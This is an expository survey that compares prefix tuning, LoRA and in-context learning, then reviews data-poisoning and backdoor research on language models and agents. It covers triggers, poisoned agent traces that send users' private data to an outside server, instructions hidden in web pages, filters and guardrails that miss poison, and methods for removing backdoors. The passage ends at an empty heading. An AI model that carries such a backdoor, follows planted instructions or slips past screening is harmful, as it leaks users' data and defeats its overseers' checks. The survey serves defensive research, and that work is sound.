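In theory, a prefix can bring out a skill the base model already has, but may fail if the task requires the model to attend to its input in a new way. Petrov and colleagues tested this on small models. They trained a one-layer model to sort numbers in ascending order, then tried to adapt it to descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a one-position prefix reached 0%. When a model had learned four tasks in pretraining and had no indication of which one to perform, a prefix could select any of them with at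 least 90% accuracy.

A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a model that had learned to sort numbers and to add 1 to them scored 93% on doing both together, but only 1% on a new task, replacing each number with how many times it appears in the list. In a separate test on that new task, a rank-1 LoRA adapter scored 92%, while a prefix with the same number of trained weights scored 0%.

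The formula also applies to written prompts, because their tokens supply keys and values as a prefix does. Petrov and colleagues therefore predicted that prompting could not teach a model to translate into a language it had never seen, however many translated sentences the prompt contained.

However, the proof covers a single attention layer whose inputs stay the same. The next layer computes its queries and keys from outputs that the prefix has already shifted, so its attention pattern can change. In the first version of the paper, Petrov and colleagues wrote that these methods "cannot" learn tasks that need new attention patterns. They weakened this to "may not be able to" in the 2024 version.

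### Whether the limit holds in large models

Prefix tuning did perform poorly in some later tests, but possibly for another reason. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large models but still gave bad results. They blame a trade-off in how attention is split between the prefix and the input. A long prefix takes so much attention that the input loses influence, while a long input leaves too little for the prefix. In tests with few examples, their modified method, which moves the prefix outside the attention calculation, beat LoRA by an average of 8.1 points and ordinary prefix tuning by 29.4. That puts ordinary prefix tuning about 21 points behind LoRA.

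In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with prefixes of up to 1,024 positions. When they adapted Qwen2.5 7B to answer difficult science questions, prefix tuning scored 41.9%, higher than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They also proved that a prefix with more positions than the LoRA adapter's rank can add more new directions to a layer's output than LoRA can. Their proof is compatible with the one by Petrov and colleagues, which concerns how a layer divides its attention among the input tokens.

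The comparison may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because Gupta and colleagues attached adapters only to the key and value matrices. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA does worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices. On competition mathematics, no method improved on the base model's score of about 13%.

Trained prefixes can also replace long documents. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) describes prefixes that take up 10 to 100 times less space than the keys and values of the original text. In *Cartridges* (2025), a prefix of about 0.6 GB scored 4.5 points higher on a translation test than a LoRA adapter of the same size. Starting the training from real text also helps. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025), prefixes that began as the keys and values of worked examples outperformed both ordinary prefix tuning and LoRA.

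Even so, a soft prompt cannot adapt a model to every task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested a network that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Soft prompts tuned to adapt it to a set of only two kinds of coin improved its predictions but could not make them optimal.

Large models can still pick up some unfamiliar rules from examples. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and had models work out the new rule from solved problems. GPT-5 improved steadily up to about 32 examples. Two small Qwen2.5 models showed no clear improvement, and Llama 3 8B reached 32.7% accuracy but dropped sharply beyond 128 examples. GPT-5 may have succeeded by combining skills it already had, as the theory allows. If so, the limit matters less for large models because they have more skills to combine.

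### Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning

Prompting has its clearest advantage when there are very few examples. Skianis and Likas tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about 500 million weights, on six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or doubling a number. Without examples or training, it got almost nothing right. They then gave each method the same examples:

| Examples | In-context learning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
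|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 70.4% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 87.9% | 86.3% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 90.5% |

In-context learning barely improved after 16 examples, while LoRA and full fine-tuning were still improving. But the two trained methods depended heavily on the exact wording of the input. When Skianis and Likas replaced "Input" and "Output" with other wordings, such as "Source" and "Target", accuracy fell to 29.8% for LoRA and 24.7% for full fine-tuning. In-context learning, with its examples rewritten to match, still scored 79.9%.

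Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used up to 1,024 examples to teach 18 open models artificial languages that none could have seen in pretraining. They tested whether each model gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning for most models when the test strings came from the same language as the examples, but the two methods did equally well on different languages. Ghosh and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements partly to unfair comparisons, such as giving one method more examples or fine-tuning for only one pass.

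How well prompting works compared with fine-tuning also depends on the task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested 18 models on three groups of behaviours. Four examples in the prompt raised the average score (out of 1) for the three groups by 0.30, 0.60 and 0.02, while LoRA raised it by 0.57, 0.94 and 0.87. However, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models sometimes generalised better from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning on it.

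Prompting has also beaten LoRA with far less data. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of classifying illegal advertising, prompting with 64 examples outperformed LoRA training on 5,200. The study used a standard LoRA configuration, so an unsuitable learning rate may explain part of the gap.

For classification with plenty of labelled data, a small fine-tuned model can still be the better choice. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) collects results on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In separate studies, RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 90.2% after fine-tuning, while Llama 3.1 8B scored about 67% with examples in the prompt. In the paper's own tests on small open models, a few examples often worked as well as many.

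A task with many categories can use far more examples. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Accuracy levelled off at 50 to 70 examples per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by 2% to 3%. A larger Llama model gained only a little from extra examples when translating.

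### The cost of each query

In-context learning needs no training, but the model has to process the examples with every query. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025), about 1,000 examples filled 30,000 tokens. Adding them to a 50-token ticket makes the input about 600 times as long. A server can store the examples' keys and values and reuse them for the next ticket. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, these take up about 4 GB, and every new token still has to attend to them.

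Without such storage, training soon saves more computation than it uses. In the same paper, LoRA training took 30 passes over the examples, so 30,000 tokens of examples would mean processing 900,000 tokens. Training with LoRA takes roughly twice as much computation per token as reading a prompt, so the total is about the same as for 60 queries with the full prompt. After training, neither a merged adapter nor full fine-tuning adds computation to a query, and a 20-vector soft prompt adds only 20 positions.

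On school mathematics problems, Gupta and colleagues' trained prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best prompt with examples and used 90% less computation per query. With the prefix, the model's answers to the science questions were also 34% shorter than the fully fine-tuned model's, which saves computation because a model generates one token at a time.

### Editing and deleting prompts

A company can delete a customer's ticket from a written prompt without retraining anything. It can also try the same prompt on another model, although the results may differ.

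A soft prompt is a file of trained numbers that usually do not correspond to any words. The company can't find a customer's ticket in the file and cut it out, so to remove the ticket's influence it has to delete the ticket from the training data and train the soft prompt again. Like an adapter, a soft prompt works only with the base model it was made for. Neither written nor soft prompts change the base model's weights, so the company can return to the original model by removing the prompt.

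## Checking the training data for planted examples

All of these methods except a written instruction without examples depend on example data, and a company rarely writes all of it itself. It may buy labelled tickets from a contractor, download a public dataset or have another model write sample answers. Any of these sources could contain poisoned examples.

### Why a few examples are enough

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 support tickets. Of these, 100 describe emergencies but contain the same unusual phrase and are labelled "routine". The model can lower its loss on all 100 at once by learning that the phrase means "routine", instead of memorising each ticket. All 100 therefore push the weights towards that rule, and the other 9,900 barely counteract it because they don't contain the phrase.

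Clean accuracy stays the same because ordinary test tickets don't contain the phrase either. If the 100 mislabelled tickets didn't contain the phrase, they would contradict the correctly labelled emergencies, and the model might get worse at recognising emergencies in general. This is called untargeted poisoning, and an ordinary accuracy test can reveal it if the damage is large enough.

A backdoor does not require wrong labels. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProAttack, in which every poisoned example has its correct label. The trigger is an ordinary-looking instruction that appears only with examples of one class. In a test on film reviews with BERT-large, the attack success rate was 99.92%, and accuracy on clean reviews was 93.00% with poisoning and 92.88% without it.

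The group also tried the attack on summaries of radiology reports. According to NTU Singapore's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025), the poisoned model wrongly answered "no treatment needed" 78% to 81% of the time when the trigger was present.

Correct labels make poisoned examples harder to spot but weaken the training signal. Training pushes up the score of the given label by an amount proportional to 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. If a model is 95% sure that a review is positive, the push is 0.05 for a "positive" label and 0.95, or 19 times as strong, for a "negative" one. This helps explain why correctly labelled poison can take more examples to work. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (Gupta and Krishna, 2023) reports that it can take up to ten times as many as mislabelled poison.

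### Whether the number or the share matters

Souly and colleagues found that a large dataset mostly does not dilute the effect of a few poisoned examples, in fine-tuning as well as in pretraining. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, and added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger followed the request. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The Llama models still behaved normally without the trigger. The attack success rate followed the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

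Batching may explain why the size of the dataset matters so little. Souly and colleagues went through the data once in batches of 32, so each poisoned example made up one thirty-second of its batch and pushed the weights about equally hard whether the dataset was large or small. More clean data only adds batches without the trigger, which do little to weaken the backdoor.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-weight model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. They tested only a few simple backdoors, and more complex behaviour may take more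 examples.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied a more complex case, that of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools or web pages. Developers often train agents on traces, which record what an earlier agent saw and did at each step. Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned traces that taught an agent to send a user's private information to an outside server when it saw a trigger. They used full fine-tuning and first tested the attack on customer-service tasks for a shop, with about 4,000 clean traces:

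| Poisoned traces | Size relative to the clean data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |

The backdoor went from almost useless to almost completely reliable as the number of poisoned traces rose from 80 to 100. A trial with slightly too few poisoned examples could therefore give a false impression of safety.

For web browsing, Boisvert and colleagues used about 45,000 training examples. The smallest number of poisoned examples with any effect was 225, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. That was about 1% of the data, the same share that had failed completely in the shop tasks. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, although the tasks and triggers also differed. The number needed also varies from task to task, so no fixed count is safe for every dataset.

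With 200 poisoned traces in the shop tasks, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100% of the time on versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion, so the larger models were no safer. The wording of the trigger also affected the success rate. In the web tasks, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger of natural text worked 98.2% of the time, while a seemingly random string of the same length worked only 8.4% of the time.

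The attacker may not need access to the dataset. Many developers record traces of a strong model working on real websites or with real tools, then train a smaller model on them. Boisvert and colleagues hid malicious instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and the strong model followed some of them while the traces were being collected. Training on these traces raised the rate at which the smaller models followed the same instructions from 17% to 100% in the shop tasks and from 41% to 92% in the web tasks.

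These results make a percentage limit on outside data a poor safeguard. A contractor allowed to supply up to 1% of the data can add 10 examples to a dataset of 1,000, but 1,000 examples to a dataset of 100,000. A limit on the number of examples from each source would not grow with the dataset.

### Poisoned examples in a prompt

In an early direct comparison, Wen and colleagues tested whether LoRA, soft prompts and in-context learning were equally easy to backdoor. They adapted GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 7B to sort text into categories, such as types of news story. The LoRA adapters had a rank of 16, the soft prompts had 10 vectors, and the written prompts for in-context learning contained four examples. They used poisoning rates from 10% to 75% for LoRA and soft prompts, and poisoned one, two or three of the four examples in the written prompts.

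Models trained with LoRA or soft prompts learned the backdoor with only a small loss of clean accuracy, and did so more reliably at higher poisoning rates. In-context learning stayed close to random guessing, even with three of the four examples poisoned. Placing the poisoned example first or last in the prompt made little difference.

Wen and colleagues suggest that four examples are too few to override what the model has already learned. This fits the earlier finding that examples in a prompt help largely by showing the format and the possible labels. But the methods received different amounts of data. For one dataset, LoRA had 300 clean examples, so even the lowest poisoning rate meant about 30 poisoned ones. The adapter was trained on each of these five times, for a total of about 150 exposures to poisoned text.

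Later attacks on prompts have done much better. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 attacks, some made through the prompt and others through adapter training. The table shows some of their success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat. The first row gives the rate expected from random guessing if every label were equally common.

| Attack | Film reviews, 2 labels | News topics, 4 labels | Encyclopedia entries, 14 labels |
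|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| ICLAttack, in the prompt | 43.5% | 22.5% | 10.6% |
| DecodeTrust, in the prompt | 92.3% | 27.1% | 10.4% |
| IBAttack, in the prompt | 100% | 97.6% | 50.4% |
| BadNets, through an adapter | 51.5% | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| CBA, through an adapter | 55.3% | 99.8% | 100% |
| ITBA, through an adapter | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The choice of attack mattered as much as the adaptation method. BadNets did no better than guessing despite changing the adapter's weights, while IBAttack worked well on two of the three datasets without any training. Overall, Liu and colleagues found that attacks through adapters were more successful on classification tasks and reduced clean accuracy less. Clean accuracy on the encyclopedia entries was 73% with IBAttack and about 98% with the adapter attacks.

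The near-chance result of Wen and colleagues therefore applies to a simple attack with four examples, and does not show that prompts are safe in general. One practical advantage of a prompt is that a person can read four examples before using them and delete any that look suspicious. This is harder with the thousands of examples that some models can now take.

### Whether LoRA resists backdoors

Wen and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from their results whether LoRA is safer. There is a theoretical reason to think it might be. Suppose training moves the weights so little that the model's output changes in proportion to the change in the weights, which is called the neural tangent kernel approximation. The influence of one training example on the answer to another input then depends on how similar their gradients are.

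LoRA restricts training to a limited set of directions. Under this approximation, the adapted model treats inputs that differ only in a small detail as more similar, so its answers change more smoothly between them. A backdoor needs a sharp change, because the same ticket must get different labels with and without the trigger. LoRA should therefore learn the backdoor more slowly.

The same smoothness should make untargeted poisoning worse, because a smoother model spreads the error from a wrongly labelled ticket to similar tickets. A more flexible model can fit that ticket as an isolated exception.

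Researchers who developed this argument in 2025 found both effects in experiments. LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning but suffered more from untargeted poisoning. However, backdoors often still worked with LoRA, succeeding about 85% to 89% of the time on LLaMA 3.2 3B. The argument also assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values, which is less likely at the high learning rates that suit LoRA.

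The group behind ProAttack proposed LoRA as a defence. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, an account of the group's 2025 journal article, reports that training a low-rank adapter on the poisoned data substantially lowered attack success and mostly preserved clean accuracy. Prompt tuning and VeRA, another method that trains few weights, had a similar effect. But attack success rose again at higher ranks. Zhao Shuai, the journal article's first author, told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task and that LoRA remains limited as a general defence.

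Wen and colleagues' results contradict the group's explanation that a backdoor can form only if training updates all the weights. A backdoor still formed in their soft prompts for GPT-2 XL, which contained only 10 × 1,600 = 16,000 trained numbers, compared with the model's 1.5 billion weights.

Differences between the experiments, including how the poisoned examples were labelled, better explain the conflicting results. Wen and colleagues gave their poisoned examples the attacker's label regardless of the text, so only the trigger explained the label. ProAttack's poisoned examples are correctly labelled, so the text already explains the label. Once the model has learned the ordinary task, its loss on these examples is low, and training on them does little to teach it the trigger. A low-rank adapter may learn the task without learning much about the trigger. The group designed its defence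 for correctly labelled poison and has not yet established how well it works against wrongly labelled poison.

The studies also differ in rank and poisoning rate. Wen and colleagues used rank 16 and a poisoning rate of at least 10%, which gave the adapters the capacity to learn the backdoor and many examples of it. The ProAttack group found protection only at low ranks. But a very low rank can also hurt ordinary performance, as the comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning showed for harder tasks. A team that raises the rank to improve its results may therefore lose the protection without noticing.

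The learning rate could matter just as much. Wen and colleagues trained LoRA at a rate of 0.001 with a multiplier of 1. The product is close to the best values in the two tuning studies discussed earlier, so their adapters were probably learning at nearly full speed. If an experiment trains LoRA at a rate chosen for full fine-tuning, the adapter learns everything more slowly, including the backdoor, and may look resistant only because its training was incomplete.

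A fair test would train both methods on the same poisoned data, each at its best learning rate, and repeat this at several ranks and with both correct and wrong labels. Until such a test shows that a low rank gives protection, a team should not rely on it. LoRA may even be a disadvantage if the base model already contains a backdoor, because LoRA tends not to remove it. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines this problem.

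### Screening the examples

The first step is to record where each example came from. If a team then finds a poisoned example, it can remove everything from the same source and retrain from the base model, without having to search the whole dataset. Zhao Shuai warns that attackers could tamper with publicly shared instruction templates, so the record should cover templates as well as texts and labels. For agent traces, it should also list the websites and tools the agent used.

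Reading a random sample of the data is useful but can miss a small attack. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If 100 of 4,000 are poisoned, as in the shop tasks, a sample of only 100 misses them all about 8% of the time. Even when the sample contains a poisoned example, the reader has to recognise it, and it may look normal.

Checking labels catches the simplest attacks. A team can have a second person or an independent model relabel the examples, then review those where the labels differ. However, Gupta and Krishna note that poisoned examples with correct labels resist both relabelling and data cleaning.

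A team can also count words and phrases to find those that are rare in ordinary text but nearly always appear with the same label in the training data. This can find a planted nonsense word, but it will also flag many harmless phrases. In a set of support tickets, for example, "cannot log in" may nearly always be labeled "urgent" for good reason. A word count may also miss a trigger based on a topic or writing style.

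Automatic text filters have similar weaknesses. The ProAttack group tested four established defences:

- ONION looks for words that make a sentence less natural.
- SCPD rewrites the text with a fixed sentence structure.
- Back-translation translates the text into another language and back.
- Fine-pruning removes parts of the trained model that ordinary inputs hardly use.

None of the defences stopped the attack consistently, and some also lowered accuracy on clean data. NTU Singapore reports that 97% to 100% of the attacks got past earlier defences in one scenario and 21% to 85% in another. ONION has little to detect because ProAttack's trigger is a normal sentence.

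Guardrail models, language models trained to flag harmful content, did no better on poisoned agent traces. Boisvert and colleagues ran four of them over the training data. The table shows how many poisoned and clean examples each flagged when the attacker tampered with the dataset directly.

| Guardrail model | Web tasks: poisoned flagged | Web tasks: clean flagged | Shop tasks: poisoned flagged | Shop tasks: clean flagged |
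|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged more than half of the clean shop traces because they contained addresses and card numbers, which are normal in customer service. The poisoned step is hard to recognise because sending data to a server can be legitimate or harmful, depending on what the user asked for.

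AprielGuard did much better when the attacker hid instructions in web pages. It flagged 69.3% of the poisoned examples and no clean ones, presumably because the hidden instructions were still visible in the traces. But the dataset had 1,242 poisoned examples, so more than 370 would have remained after filtering, and 225 were enough to have some effect in the direct attack. The number of poisoned examples a filter misses therefore matters as well as the percentage it catches.

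### Testing the trained model

If some poisoned examples get past these checks, a team may still be able to detect the backdoor in the finished model, but not with ordinary performance tests. In the shop tasks, training on traces from the tampered environment raised a Qwen2.5 7B agent's task success from 22.6% to 43.8%, so the team would have no reason to suspect a problem from these results.

A held-out trigger test is more useful. The team takes ordinary examples held out of training, inserts a suspicious phrase and checks whether the answers change. In the ticket example, it could add each rare phrase from the training data to 200 urgent tickets. If one phrase turns nearly all of them into "routine", the team should look up where that phrase came from. It should also run the test on the base model, since some phrases legitimately change a ticket's meaning. To look for an attack like ProAttack,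 the team could run the same inputs with every instruction template in the training data and compare the answers.

A test phrase may need to match the trigger closely to activate the backdoor. The models that Souly and colleagues backdoored mostly behaved normally when they saw a similar but different trigger, so a near guess would usually have missed the backdoor. Some backdoors are less precise. In Liu and colleagues' tests on tweets with Llama 2 7B Chat, false triggers activated one backdoor 99% of the time, but five others only about 9% to 11% of the time. A failed search therefore rules out little beyond the phrases that the team tried.

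When testing an agent, the team can also have another model review each action. Boisvert and colleagues tried three versions of GPT-5 as reviewers. In the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action and raised no false alarms, while the full GPT-5 caught only 29%. In the shop tasks, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of the harmless cases. A team therefore needs to retest a reviewer before using it in a new setting.

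Testing a smaller model to save money can also give misleading results. Li and colleagues tried an attack in which poison in one language creates a backdoor that works in others. Earlier research reported near-perfect success on larger models, but the attack failed completely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. The weaker result for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model is consistent with this. The final trigger test should use the model the team plans to deploy, with the same adaptation method and settings.

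Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when every training example is harmless, so a team needs to test refusals separately from its search for triggers. They also found that defences designed for one stage, such as data preparation or training, rarely stopped attacks from another stage.

If a test reveals a backdoor, the team should remove the suspect source and repeat the adaptation from the original base model. Further training on clean data is less reliable, since the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted still worked more than 90% of the time after such training. Starting again solves the problem only if the base model itself has no backdoor.

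## Checking the base model for inherited backdoors

A downloaded base model may already contain a backdoor, so a team can screen every fine-tuning example and still end up with a compromised model. The publisher may have planted the backdoor, someone may have altered the files later, or an outsider may have poisoned the web text that an honest publisher used for pretraining.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on text that included 0.1% poison. Zhang then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the largest agent ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. The agents behaved normally without the trigger. Larger models were more vulnerable, and the attack still worked some of the time when the share of poison fell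 to 0.0005%.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Suppose a company downloads a base model that labels any ticket containing "mn" as "routine", and fine-tunes it on 10,000 clean tickets. None of these tickets contains "mn", so the backdoor never adds to the loss and training does not directly correct it. The backdoor disappears only if the updates for the new task happen to change the weights it depends on. A model can lose some of its general abilities during fine-tuning in the same way.

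Full fine-tuning can overwrite the weights that produce the backdoor. LoRA leaves those weights frozen and adds a correction, which has to be strong enough to counteract them. A written or soft prompt also leaves them unchanged. If the user later removes the adapter or prompt, the original base model remains, including its backdoor.

### How much each method removes

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, a January 2026 paper by Luong and Chen, compares the methods on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA. Each model started with a backdoor that worked more than 95% of the time and was then fine-tuned on clean data for one of three tasks. The table shows the attack success rate afterwards, with "mn" as the trigger. The last column covers Luong and Chen's modified version of LoRA.

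| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Modified LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 77.6% | 99.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT, product reviews | 43.2% | 92.6% | 2.7% |
| BERT, grammar | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 13.8% | 99.7% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, product reviews | 46.1% | 99.9% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa, grammar | 99.9% | 100% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA, film reviews | 33.7% | 100% | 2.3% |
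| LLaMA, product reviews | 99.6% | 100% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA, grammar | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

LoRA left the backdoor almost intact every time. Full fine-tuning usually weakened it on the two review tasks but had no real effect on the grammar task. The pattern was similar when the trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I watched this 3D movie". Across both triggers, full fine-tuning left the attack success rate above 90% in 8 of 18 tests, so it does not reliably remove a backdoor.

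The grammar result may be due to how the attacker planted the backdoor. Luong and Chen assume that the attacker doesn't have the user's data and uses substitute data instead. For the grammar task, the substitute was film reviews, so learning grammar may not have disturbed the weights involved in the backdoor. But this does not explain why the backdoor in LLaMA survived training on product reviews, since the substitute there was also reviews.

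Accuracy on inputs without the trigger did not show whether the backdoor still worked. On film reviews, RoBERTa scored 95.4% after full fine-tuning and 95.7% after LoRA, but the backdoor worked 13.8% of the time in the fully fine-tuned model and 99.7% of the time in the LoRA model.

Filtering the inputs helped with some triggers. For LLaMA on film reviews, the ONION word filter cut the attack success rate of the trigger "mn" to 22.6%. The filter had almost no effect when the trigger was the ordinary sentence, which still worked 99.1% of the time.

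### Why LoRA's correction is too weak

Luong and Chen argue that the main problem is the strength and direction of the change LoRA makes, rather than its low rank, the explanation given in earlier studies. Like Shuttleworth and colleagues, they split the matrices into directions ranked by strength. In BERT and RoBERTa, the strongest direction in LoRA's change was far weaker than the strongest in the base model's matrix.

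They work out how much a user would have to scale up the change to suppress a backdoor. For a single layer that turns a list of numbers into a score for each label, the multiplier α/r has to exceed

s* = b/(c − t) × S₀/S₁

Here S₀ is the strength of the strongest direction in the base matrix, and S₁ is the same for LoRA's change, BA. The other three numbers are fractions:

- b is how strongly the base matrix pushes a triggered input towards the attacker's label.
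- c is how strongly LoRA's change pushes a clean input towards the correct label.
- t is how much of that push the trigger can cancel.

With invented values of S₀ = 20, S₁ = 1, b = 0.6, c = 0.5 and t = 0.2, the multiplier has to exceed 0.6/0.3 × 20 = 40. The LoRA settings in the experiments gave multipliers of only 1 or 2. If the trigger could not cancel any of the push, t would be 0 and the threshold would fall to 24. If t stayed at 0.2 but LoRA's change were ten times as strong, the threshold would fall to 4.

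The paper's proof mistakenly assumes that the backdoor's strength is at least b, but the argument requires it to be at most b. The formula is still correct if b is the backdoor's exact strength.

An experiment on LLaMA by Luong and Chen supports the general idea. As they scaled up a trained LoRA adapter, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, but at a multiplier of 128 clean accuracy fell too.

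This explanation suggests that the learning rate matters too. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds stronger new directions and forgets more at high learning rates, so high rates might also remove more of a backdoor. Luong and Chen chose among three rates to make sure training converged, but they do not report how each rate affected the backdoor.

When the poison is in the user's own data instead, changing the model only weakly may be an advantage, as the ProAttack group's results at low ranks suggested.

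### A version of LoRA that forgets more

Luong and Chen's modified method, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), randomly switches off part of the base model's contribution during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself. It also penalizes overlap between the adapter's directions and the base model's. After training, it scales up the adapter in the top three layers until its strongest direction is as strong as the base model's.

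The first change had the largest effect on LLaMA. On film reviews with the "mn" trigger, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 23.0% on its own, while the penalty alone cut it to 77.5%. All three changes together cut it to 2.3%. Clean accuracy usually stayed within about two points of ordinary LoRA's, and each training step took 6% to 17% longer.

RoRA was less reliable on the grammar task when the trigger was the ordinary sentence. The attack still worked 60.1% of the time on BERT and 74.9% on RoBERTa. On film reviews with the same trigger, full fine-tuning worked better than RoRA for RoBERTa, with the attack succeeding 9.4% of the time compared with 17.1%.

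The comparison also favours RoRA. Its figures are the best of several runs, while those for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA come from a 2024 study led by Zhao Shuai. A real user could not pick the best run, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger.

Choosing RoRA's settings raises the same problem, because a user with a different model would not know which setting had worked. On LLaMA, RoRA worked well when it switched off 10% of the base model's contribution, but at 5% the attack succeeded 54.1% of the time. RoRA can't make an untrusted base model safe, but it looks like a useful extra precaution for someone who has to use LoRA.

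### Removing unknown backdoors from agents

Another approach is to add a second backdoor on purpose. The defender picks a trigger and an action, trains the model to link them, and then trains it to stop, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents based on Qwen3 8B. The triggers included the user's location and language, and the planted actions included deleting files, transferring money and changing a password.

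In 15 of 115 runs, the second backdoor did not take hold. In the other 100, adding it had these effects on the original:

| Effect on the original backdoor | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Agent still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Still worked | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 runs in the second row, the original trigger now set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time. A defender should therefore choose a harmless action for the second backdoor.

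The next step, training the agent to ignore the new trigger, removed most of the remaining backdoors. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training examples showed the agent simply completing the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they showed it announcing the trigger and refusing the harmful action. Both sets of runs deliberately included many backdoors that had survived the first step.

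Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. With two to four already present, adding another erased the originals in only 28 of 78 cases. Training the agent to ignore the added backdoor still cleared 19 of 21. Even when Huang and colleagues removed one of the original backdoors using its real trigger, 8 of the 60 others survived. In one case, the agent still transferred money every time the user wrote in French.

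Huang and colleagues found that the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA did not reliably predict whether a backdoor survived the first step. This does not necessarily contradict Luong and Chen's results, because Huang and colleagues trained agents on a new trigger and did not test ordinary training on clean data. Learning a new trigger gives an agent a competing response to unusual details in its input, which training on clean tickets or film reviews does not do. Huang and colleagues also paired backdoors at random and used the same default learning rate for both methods, and the shared rate probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

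It is also unknown whether LoRA would work as well for the second step. Huang and colleagues used full fine-tuning in all 40 runs of that step, both to add the second backdoor and to remove it.

Whether a backdoor survived also depended on how the attacker had made the training examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived and recreated them with examples generated by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but adding a second backdoor erased four of the five. A defence that removes one version of a backdoor may therefore fail on another version with the same trigger and action.

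The agents in these tests announced each trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", which an attacker would not need. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase, and this may explain why no original backdoor survived intact when the second backdoor had a trigger of the same type.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive further training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a demanding test of such a backdoor, in which the user fine-tunes the model first on clean data for the task the attacker targeted, then on programming and mathematics. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

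A defender who knows something about the trigger can repair the model more precisely. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that edits the weights directly, without training. Removing the backdoor's direction entirely also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, because that direction overlapped with the part used for refusals. The method therefore protects that part. Across six attacks and two model families, attacks succeeded less often after this method than after the rival defences.

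### Backdoors that wait for adaptation

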